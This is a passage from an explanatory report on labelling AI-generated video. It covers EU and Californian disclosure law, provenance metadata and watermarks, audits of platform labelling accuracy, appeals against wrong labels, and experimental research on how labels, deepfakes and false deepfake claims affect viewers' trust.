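In August 2026, shortly after the Californian law and most of Article 50 took effect, WITNESS and Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for checking tools from thirteen companies. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI's Grok, along with makers of AI avatars and audio. The researchers could not find a dedicated public tool for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a tool that correctly identified all the test images from its own generator.

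Indicator said companies without the tools appeared to be breaking current law. That seems right for California, because the researchers chose companies that outside traffic estimates put above the state's million-user threshold. It was less clear for the EU, where generators already on the market still had until December to comply. SB 1000 has since expressly allowed companies to use a third party's tool, so a company without its own may now comply.

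The result for images is troubling because each tool only had to recognise output from a generator its own company controlled, which is easier than detecting AI content in general. But the result doesn't give an error rate for video, and a failure could occur because the generator left out the mark or because the tool missed it.

The EU's grace period for older generators ended on 2 December, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day. No fine under Article 50 or California's act seems to have become public by 5 December, but three days is too short to judge EU enforcement against those generators. National authorities will handle most EU enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office will handle some cases, including systems from companies that also make the underlying model.

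California had longer, but under SB 1000 its authorities can't continue a lawsuit filed before 30 September if the conduct would be legal under the amended law. For instance, a case about a missing visible-label option would have to end.

On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images or videos of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Labelling such a video doesn't make it acceptable under the ban, because the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing it is real.

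### Open-weight models and people who mean to deceive

Article 50 may not require anyone to mark or label some AI-generated videos. Suppose someone in the EU downloads an open-weight model, deletes the step that adds a mark, generates a video of a fake flood for personal amusement and posts it. If the developer published only a model, and not a complete AI system, it may be outside Article 50, because the Guidelines exclude open-source components. The person who made the video is acting privately, and the platform only distributes it. However, someone who built a public app from the model would be a provider and would have to mark its output.

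If a company had paid for the same clip to use as propaganda, it would be a deployer and would have to disclose the deepfake. But a company that hides its involvement is unlikely to add a label, and an authority would first have to find out who made the video. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may apply in either case, but enforcing them also requires identifying who made the video.

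California tries to act earlier, by regulating the sites where people download models. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required disclosure. This could remove some unmarked systems from well-known sites, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. A user could also download a system that marks its output and then remove the marking step. The act's daily penalties don't mention hosting sites, so a site that keeps an unmarked system online may not commit a new violation each day.

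The act also covers companies that license a generator to others and learn that an identifiable customer has disabled its disclosures. Within 72 hours, the company must either end the customer's permission to use the generator or notify the customer, who then has to restore the disclosures or stop using it. The company doesn't have to monitor its customers, and it would have difficulty notifying someone who downloaded the generator anonymously.

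The laws could still help platforms find many more of the generated videos among ordinary uploads. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, signed records let the platform find only 20 of the 200 generated videos. Suppose the laws raised the share of generated videos with marks from 50% to 90%, and raised the share of records that survive from 20% to 80% by stopping platforms from stripping them. The platform would then find 144 of the 200, and the generated share of the remaining uploads would fall from 1.8% to about 0.6%.

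However, the 56 videos that it missed would probably include a larger share from people who had removed the marks, or chosen a generator without them, than the original 200 did.

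## From signals to a label: how platforms decide, and how often they succeed

Big platforms miss much of the AI content they could identify. In a March 2026 audit of generated images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two in three and Instagram one in seven, even though the auditor did not try to hide where the files came from. Many misses came from mismatches between the software that writes records and the software that reads them. Platforms also put AI labels on pictures people took themselves. Since 2 December 2026, Instagram has limited the reach of posts it believes are realistic, AI-generated and unlabelled.

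### What happens to an upload

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to generate a 15-second clip of a flooded high street and posts it. The tool has attached a signed record and hidden a watermark in the picture. The platform should read the record first, before re-encoding destroys it. The platform also has to save the result in its own database, since the copies it sends to viewers may no longer contain the evidence.

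YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, lists three things that can trigger an automatic label: use of YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata in the file, and a finding by its internal systems. The flood clip would be labeled because of its metadata. Taken literally, the rule would also cover real footage from a Sony camera that signs its files. YouTube's May 2026 announcement of the current system, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, refers more narrowly to metadata showing that a video is fully AI-generated, which is presumably what the company looks for.

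TikTok also reads C2PA records and runs its own detection models. The records can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere and upload it again, so TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced an invisible watermark for videos made with TikTok's AI tools and for uploads with Content Credentials. If someone downloads the flood clip from TikTok and posts it there again without its record, TikTok could use the watermark to restore the label.

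LinkedIn shows a small icon on images and videos with C2PA data. According to GDPRLocal's *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, clicking it shows whether AI generated or edited any part, which app or device the person used, and who signed the record and when. The icon therefore means only that a record exists, so a signed camera video could have the icon too. LinkedIn says it can't yet identify all AI-generated content.

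Instagram's owner, Meta, treats generated and edited material differently. In spring 2026, Meta's help page said that a post would get a visible "AI info" label if its signals showed that AI had created it. If they showed only that AI had modified it, the information would be in a menu. Few people look for such details. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reported more than a trillion views of the label on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, but only about 60 million taps or other actions, or roughly one for every 17,000 views.

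The companies explain much less about watermarks. YouTube doesn't list them as a separate trigger, although its internal systems may well read SynthID, the watermark of its parent company, Google. If the flood clip had lost its record and came from a company whose watermark the platform can't read, the platform could rely only on a detector and the uploader's word.

YouTube began using its new detection signals in May 2026. If an uploader doesn't say whether they used AI and the system detects significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label. Neither YouTube's announcement nor TikTok's gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

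### What the uploader has to declare

YouTube, TikTok and Instagram all require uploaders to declare realistic AI-generated video, but the rules are harder to apply to edited footage. YouTube asks for a declaration if AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or creates a realistic scene that never happened. It exempts edits that are mainly aesthetic and wouldn't mislead anyone about what happened, such as a generated backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move. On TikTok, a changed background needs a label if it misleads viewers, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide from the social media software company Hootsuite.

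The mayor's interview with a city view behind her would probably need no declaration on either platform, but the version with a flooded street would need one on both. LinkedIn only recommends disclosure, according to Ramonov's (2026) comparison of the platforms' published rules, *Should You Remove the AI Label on Social Media Posts?*

Uploaders can lie, so platforms also need a response to undeclared AI-generated video. YouTube can add a label by hand. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, it may remove their videos or suspend them from the programme that pays them. TikTok may label, restrict or remove undeclared video.

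Instagram tightened its rules on 2 December. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it will notify creators when it limits the reach of undeclared AI content. To get the post back into recommendations, the creator must either declare that they used AI or request a review. Accounts that keep posting such content will lose recommendations altogether. A creator whose real footage is wrongly flagged can honestly choose only the review, but a false declaration may well be quicker, so some people may label their own camera footage as AI.

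When a platform labels the flood clip, viewers still have to notice the label. Since May, YouTube has put the label for realistic video directly below the player, or over the picture in a Short. Labels for animated or unrealistic video are in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

### Why "no mark found" must not become "real"

Suppose 20% of uploads are generated and 60% of those carry a mark the platform can read. Of 10,000 uploads, 2,000 are generated, and the platform finds marks on 1,200 of them. The other 800 are among the 8,800 uploads with no readable mark, so an unmarked video has a 9.1% chance of being generated.

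If *g* is the share of uploads that are generated and *m* is the share of generated uploads with a readable mark, then

P(generated, given no mark) = *g*(1 − *m*) / (*g*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *g*)

Finding no mark is some evidence that a video is real, because the chance that the video is generated falls from 20% to 9.1%. It would fall only to 16.7% if 20% of generated videos had readable marks, and to 2.4% if 90% did.

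If the platform labeled all 8,800 unmarked videos "real", it would be vouching for 800 generated ones. Those 800 would probably include most of the clips whose makers meant to deceive. Someone who removed the mark from the flood clip would get it labeled "real" too.

Running a detector on the unmarked videos would help, but not enough to justify the word. With the detector assumed earlier (80% hits, 2% false alarms), 160 of the 8,000 unflagged videos (2%) would still be AI-generated. With WaveRep's measured rates after simulated reposting, about 8% would be. When people look for details, a platform can safely say only that it found no information about the video's origin.

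### What the audits found

In October 2025, reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that only YouTube added a notice. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the description to see it. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so nobody could use them to check a downloaded copy.

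A success rate can't be calculated from a single clip. But platforms process uploads automatically, so they were probably removing the records from other people's videos too. A Google spokesperson said that adoption of the standard would take time. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

The same month, Indicator published a much larger test. Over three weeks, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve over time.

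Results improved, except on Instagram, when Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC then used those results to work out which kinds of metadata each platform seemed to read. Some generators write a signed C2PA record, while others put the source type in an ordinary metadata field that IPTC defines.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata that it seemed to read |
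|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score but missed files from different companies. LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which used only the IPTC field. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's files but not Google's, because Google used a more complex C2PA record. If Indicator had tested only Google's tools, LinkedIn would have scored 100% and Pinterest close to zero. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the mix of generators, and a larger sample with the same mix would not change that.

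Instagram's result is harder to excuse. If about a third of its 105 posts came from Meta's generator, as LinkedIn's score suggests, Instagram labelled fewer than half of the posts made with its parent company's tool. Indicator also found that the upload device could affect whether a post got a label.

IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow if they made it a priority. LinkedIn's perfect score on two companies' files supports this, at least for files that are uploaded with their metadata intact.

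All three audits tested fairly easy cases. The files came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output, and the testers did not try to defeat the labels. A person who wanted the flood clip to pass as real could remove the record first, so success rates for deceptive uploads are probably lower. Indicator's totals also combine images and video, so they aren't rates for video alone. The audits predate YouTube's new detection system and Instagram's December rules, either of which could have changed the results.

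The audits also contained no human-made files, so they could not measure how often platforms wrongly label human-made work as AI, and a platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100%.

For the TU Delft master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with hashtags such as #aivideo and checked a sample by hand against each platform's rules, looking for both missing and unnecessary labels. Many TikTok videos that needed a label had none, and creators had added most of the labels that did appear. YouTube used labels more often, but frequently on videos that its rules didn't cover. Because creators had already tagged these videos as AI, TikTok was missing labels on some of the easiest videos to find.

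The companies prefer to publish totals. TikTok's count of labelled videos rose from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to more than three billion by August 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. These figures don't show what share of AI-generated videos gets a label, because the total number on TikTok is missing. The count may have risen because people are posting more AI video.

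### AI labels on human work

When Meta first tried automatic labels in 2024, it put "Made with AI" on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows a street scene in Istanbul that got the label after someone used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a speck of dust. The photographer Peter Yan complained that a real picture of Mount Fuji had been labelled too.

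Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explained that the label was based on the file's metadata, according to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*. The metadata correctly recorded that AI had been used on the picture. The mistake was to use the same label for a photo with a speck removed and an AI-generated street scene, which C2PA's source types can distinguish. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as Lawler reported in *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. Meta later moved the notice for edited pictures into the menu.

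That did not end the problem. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users whose pictures got an "AI Content" label after they removed a background with the design program Canva, while generated images went unlabelled. Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* reports that ordinary photos from Google's Pixel phones have appeared on X with a notice that AI helped make them, which caused viewers to doubt the photos. Pixel phones use a lot of software to sharpen pictures and reduce noise, and X seems to have picked up a signal in their Content Credentials, a record meant to show that a photo came from a camera.

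Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argues that metadata labels catch honest people, who leave the metadata in place, and miss deceivers, who remove it. This is a fair criticism of platforms that rely on metadata alone. But when a detector mislabels a photographer's work, the photographer can't see why.

Wrongly labelling a creator's work as AI-generated can hurt their income as well as their pride. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, describes creators who avoid AI on principle and whose audiences dislike it. Some have contracts with brands that prohibit its use. The summary gives no figures on how often such errors happen, and the creators who complain are not a random sample of those whose work is labelled.

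### Appeals and evidence

The ways to correct a label differ a great deal between platforms.

| Platform | What a creator can do about a wrong label |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Change the "AI use" answer to "No", unless the label came from YouTube's own AI tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review |
| TikTok | Nothing after posting, according to the guidance that Ramonov quotes |
| Instagram | Request a review, under the December rules |
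| Pinterest | Appeal to customer support |

YouTube's system is quick because the creator doesn't have to prove anything. That also lets someone who posts a generated video without a record remove the detector's correct label, at least until YouTube notices a pattern or reviews the video by hand.

The exception for C2PA metadata also works against careful people. An editor who keeps the records on a video may get a label that nobody can change, while one who strips them gets, at worst, a label that is easy to remove. (Ramonov argues that stripping metadata before upload forfeits the right to correct a label, but under YouTube's rule it is the metadata's presence that locks it.)

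A platform that asks for proof has to decide what to accept. Besides unused takes and project files, a creator can offer the original camera file, which a reviewer can compare with the posted version to see what changed. This would help the photographer with the speck of dust, who used AI on only a few pixels.

Some creators have no such files. In November 2026, CCTV News' *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* reported on a Beijing Internet Court case about a short written answer. The platform decided that the answer was unlabelled AI-generated text, hid it and barred the user from posting for a day. The user appealed unsuccessfully, then sued. The platform told the court that software and a human reviewer had both identified the text as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, citing trade secrets.

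The court accepted that the platform could check posts for AI. But it found that people can hardly be expected to keep drafts of something they write on the spot, whereas the platform controlled the software and could explain its result. The platform had not given a reasonable explanation, so the court held it in breach of contract and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. The court also recommended that platforms give reasons, offer a convenient way to appeal and match the penalty to the seriousness of the violation.

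The case was about text, and a court might expect more from someone who had spent a month on a film. But a bystander who films an accident on a phone is in much the same position as this user, because they may have only one file and no earlier versions to show.

### How sure a platform should be

Wrongly labeling a video as AI-generated mainly harms the person who made it, while missing a fake harms the viewers it misleads and anyone it depicts. The platform bears only part of the harm in either case, so the labeling threshold that suits its business may not be the one that does the least harm.

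Suppose that wrongly acting against a real video does harm *A*, that leaving a generated one alone does harm *B*, and that *p* is the chance that the video is generated. Acting does (1 − *p*)*A* of harm on average, and leaving the video alone does *pB*. The platform should therefore act when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

Wrongly putting a cautious label such as "may be AI-generated" on a real video might be about as bad as leaving a fake unlabelled, so a platform would add the label when a video is more than 50% likely to be AI-generated. If wrongly removing a real video is nine times as bad as leaving up a fake, the threshold for removal is 90%. If wrongly ending someone's income is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. These ratios are only illustrations, but they show why platforms shouldn't use the same detector threshold for all three penalties.

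In the earlier example, an unmarked upload had a 9.1% chance of being AI-generated, or odds of 1 to 10. A flag from the assumed detector multiplies those odds by 40, raising them to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. That would justify the cautious label but not removal.

Asking a moderator to watch the clip adds little. If a moderator with the same ability as the DF26 viewers agrees with the detector, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.2 (52.6/24.0), to 8.8 to 1, or just under 90%. The true figure would be lower if the moderator and the detector tend to make mistakes on the same clips. A useful review needs other evidence, such as the original file, the account's history or another person's footage of the event.

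YouTube's policy fits this reasoning fairly well. YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, and it takes away income only when creators repeatedly fail to disclose. When it blocks a video over a claim that the video uses an AI copy of someone's likeness, the account gets no strike, and YouTube now offers four categories of dispute, as Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

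Instagram now limits a post's reach as soon as it detects undeclared AI content, so it should require more certainty before doing this than YouTube does before applying a label. Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right", in a statement quoted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson expects the change to produce more false positives.

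When setting the threshold, a platform also has to account for the work that errors create. The assumed detector wrongly flags 160 real videos in every 10,000 uploads, or 16,000 a day on a platform with a million daily uploads. If creators appeal a quarter of these flags and each review takes ten minutes, the platform needs about 83 reviewers working eight hours a day, before counting appeals from people whose videos really were generated. Letting creators correct their own labels, as YouTube does, avoids most of this work but makes it easier to lie. If the platform reviews every appeal instead, a witness to breaking news might wait a day for an answer, by which time most of the audience may have lost interest.

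## What labels and doubt do to viewers' trust

Correct labels would help a platform stay credible but wouldn't be enough. In most experiments, an AI label makes people slightly less likely to believe what a post shows, and often does little to stop them sharing it. In one set of experiments, about half of the people who knew a video confession was fake still relied on it to judge the person in it. Labels can also change how people see unlabelled posts, and because AI video exists, people can now dismiss real footage by claiming it's AI-generated.

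### What a label changes

A label works only if people notice it. MediaScience, a research company, tested four kinds of AI disclosure in video adverts with 900 Americans. Text labels made viewers more aware that AI was involved, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. People scrolling through a feed probably notice labels less often than people in a test.

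The most detailed evidence on belief comes from still images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed. Each post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its main claim.

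In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen person who had seen the label would be less convinced than one who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that said the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

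The effects on sharing were weaker. Averaged over all the labels, people's stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.11 in the other, but the plain AI label had little effect. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people also share content because it is entertaining or personally relevant, and a label doesn't make a clip less entertaining.

The results for video look similar. Liu and Lu's *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026) reports an experiment with 617 people in which a label made AI-generated video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust in it or on willingness to keep watching such content. Disclosure may also help a short video if viewers think AI is competent and hurt it if they don't, according to The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI*.

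A platform that only wants to inform viewers can therefore use a plain AI label. To slow the spread of a misleading video, it would probably need to warn viewers that the video is misleading, which no watermark, signed record or detector can establish.

### Labelled deepfakes still persuade

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own deepfakes for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* so that nobody could have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admits taking a bribe. In another, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The researchers also filmed real versions with actors, and told some viewers before they watched that the video was a deepfake. The table shows the share of viewers who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

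| What viewers saw | Bribe (2023) | Eating meat (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, correctly flagged as a deepfake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |

Each figure comes from 34 to 60 people, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. When background noise hid the official's admission, only 10.4% of viewers thought he was guilty based on the video.

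Some warned viewers may not have believed the warning. But across the three experiments, 129 people who saw a warning and a deepfake said they thought the video was fake, and 64 of them still used what it showed to conclude that the person was guilty.

Viewers might not treat a real neighbour this way. The official was invented for the experiment, so some viewers may have taken the clip as part of a story they were supposed to follow, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Viewers also had almost no other information to judge by, although they could answer "impossible to say".

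Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 British participants a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claims she saw a local politician driving the car. A warning reduced how guilty viewers thought he was by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing did. The warning said the content was "likely to be false", so viewers could still think it might be true.

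Viewers in American and Dutch experiments found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine videos but still thought less of the politicians after watching them, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) is more hopeful, but its experiment used invented and genuine statements by Joe Biden, whose real views people could already know something about. Labels may work better when viewers have other information about the person.

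People also seem to trust what they see more than the label. In the influencer experiment, the researchers correctly warned 50 people, and 30 of them thought the video was fake. When asked why, 24 of the 30 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 6 mentioned the warning. If viewers accept a label partly because they can see something wrong with the video, labels could become less convincing as generators improve.

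Labels don't seem to weaken written arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label made no difference, although 92% of participants believed it, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages*. This is less worrying than the deepfake results, because an argument for paying college athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, while a confession is evidence only if the person actually made it.

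### Do people read "AI-generated" as "false"?

AI labels reduce people's trust in content to some extent. In the two experiments in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling the AI-generated images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims in them were true. In a British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made an article seem less accurate but didn't significantly change support for the policy it described.

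People don't treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false". In Altay and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, an "AI-generated" label lowered perceived accuracy only a third as much as a "false" label did. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images changed how much human involvement people saw in the images, but not whether people thought the images were true.

The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. This conflicts with the results for misleading images, so platforms shouldn't design their labels around it until someone replicates it.

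These findings matter for honest uses of AI, such as the broadcaster's reconstruction of a plane crash. If the reconstruction follows the flight recorder, a bare AI label could make viewers doubt an accurate report, though an explanation may help. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it cited costs or gave only a disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should tell people whether a change matters, not just describe it technically. For the reconstruction, "animation based on flight-recorder data" would do this better than "AI-generated".

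### What people infer from a missing label

When a platform labels some videos as AI-generated, people may assume the others are real. Psychologists first studied this with fact-checks. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings slightly more, which they called the *implied truth effect*. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

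In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels do the same. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. A third of the participants saw no labels, and the rest saw labels on three of the six AI images. Participants then rated whether each pictured event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

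Labelling an image "AI-generated" lowered its rating by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other images raised the rating of unlabelled ones by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the increase for AI images could easily be due to chance.

This is partly reasonable. Half of the twelve posts were real, compared with six of the nine unlabelled posts, or 67%. Someone who knew this should have raised their trust in an unlabelled post by about 17 percentage points, far more than the participants did. The extra trust becomes dangerous when people overestimate how many fakes are labelled.

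A rough calculation shows what partial labelling could do on a platform. If *m* is the share of generated posts that get a label, the average change in belief across all generated posts is

−0.091*m* + 0.019(1 − *m*)

This is zero when *m* is about 17%. Below that, labels would make people believe generated posts slightly more on average. In Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Instagram labelled only 14%, so its labels would have had almost no overall effect, while LinkedIn's 67% would have lowered the average rating by about 0.055. The formula probably exaggerates the problem when *m* is low, because people who see fewer labels have less reason to read anything into a missing one. It also assumes that results for images apply to video. Whatever the average effect, viewers would be more likely to believe the clips that escape labelling, including those whose makers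 removed the marks on purpose.

Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero because two effects cancelled out. Labels on some images implied that the others were authentic, but they also made people more suspicious of images in general. Which effect is stronger may depend on how many labels people see and what else is in the feed.

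AI labels could also make viewers more likely to believe false captions on real footage. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw AI labels became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. A 2019 flood video posted as this morning's would correctly have no AI label, and some viewers might take the missing label as evidence that the flood happened this morning.

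A platform could try to prevent the implied truth effect by labelling real posts too. The effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to some headlines. The equivalent for video would be a label for camera footage, but most real clips couldn't get one because so few people own cameras that sign video.

### Doubt about real video

Labelled AI videos can also make people doubt the human-made ones they watch next. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study from MIT, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One group first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the other watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos expressed more doubt that the later videos were authentic, had less confidence in their own judgements, and felt less socially connected.

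The MIT result and the German finding that AI labels raised trust in unlabelled posts could both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because the experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in the German experiment saw the same AI images, with or without labels, so it measured the effect of the labels. At MIT, the control group saw no AI video in the first phase, so the experiment measured the effect of watching disclosed AI video instead of human-made video. AI video may make people more suspicious, and labels may remove a little of that suspicion.

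The MIT study was small. If each group had 50 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations, so smaller effects would be easy to miss and any measured effect is imprecise. People can also grow more suspicious without any change in their ability to tell real video from fake (*d′*), so more doubt doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. It is unclear whether the doubt would last until the next day.

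General warnings can have a similar effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded viewers that deepfakes exist, without mentioning the video they were about to see, even those who watched the real version believed less strongly in the official's guilt. Their belief fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, yet they were not significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. The researchers advise against such warnings because they weaken real evidence without helping people identify fakes.

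### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise their five experiments on whether politicians can gain this advantage. More than 15,000 American adults read about or watched real scandals in which politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a false statement in which the politician either claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents for spreading lies.

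The tactic worked for written reports. In the two experiments that compared text with video, it raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In one of them, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Three of the four tests with video found no significant gain. The fourth, in an experiment conducted just after the November 2022 elections, found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents.

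This is reassuring, but the researchers collected the video results in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. Half of the videos were also somewhat familiar to participants.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an early 2024 experiment with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The deepfake claim led to leadership ratings 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than the apology did, and made participants more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

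The experiment shows that lying can work better than apologising, but it can't show whether lying works better than silence, because no group saw the video without a response. An apology confirms the allegation, which could account for much of the gap. The researchers attribute only 0.20 of the 1.22 points to people's greater suspicion of the video. The result weakens the earlier finding that video is hard to deny, but does not overturn it.

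People have already disbelieved real footage in this way. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) recounts that in January 2019, after months without a public appearance, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video that some in the military took for a fake. They attempted a coup, and the president later confirmed that the video was real. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) links the suspicion to his unnatural speech. The case shows that people can act on a false suspicion before anyone establishes whether a video is real. It wasn't a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because Bongo gained nothing from the doubt.

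It is hard to tell from online comments how often viewers doubt that footage is real, because someone who calls a video "fake" may be rejecting the story that came with it. For this reason, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, put distrust of the footage and distrust of the story in the same category.

A platform can also create a liar's dividend by wrongly labeling a real video as AI-generated. In the bribery experiment, a false deepfake warning on the real video cut the share of viewers who held its contents against the official from 89.7% to 65.8%. Part of that drop came from the general warning, and the drop was much smaller for the influencer. But a guilty official could still benefit from a false AI label, and would have a reason to forge a watermark to get one.

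### Should people trust the file or the source?

People who favour signals on each file can point out that much important footage comes from strangers. A bystander who films a police beating has no reputation, and a newsroom may need hours to find another witness. A camera signature is added at recording, software can check it on millions of uploads, and the bystander can cite it if the police call the video AI-generated. The German study of deepfake claims suggests that such evidence could matter, since viewers who had only the politician's word tended to follow it. But neither team that studied the liar's dividend showed viewers a signature, so these experiments don't show whether one would help.

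Others argue that credibility rests on sources, context and corroboration. Anyone has always been able to invent a written quotation, so readers judge one by who published it and whether others confirm it. Video may be becoming more like text in this respect. File signals don't show whether a caption is true, and AI labels may make false captions on real pictures more believable.

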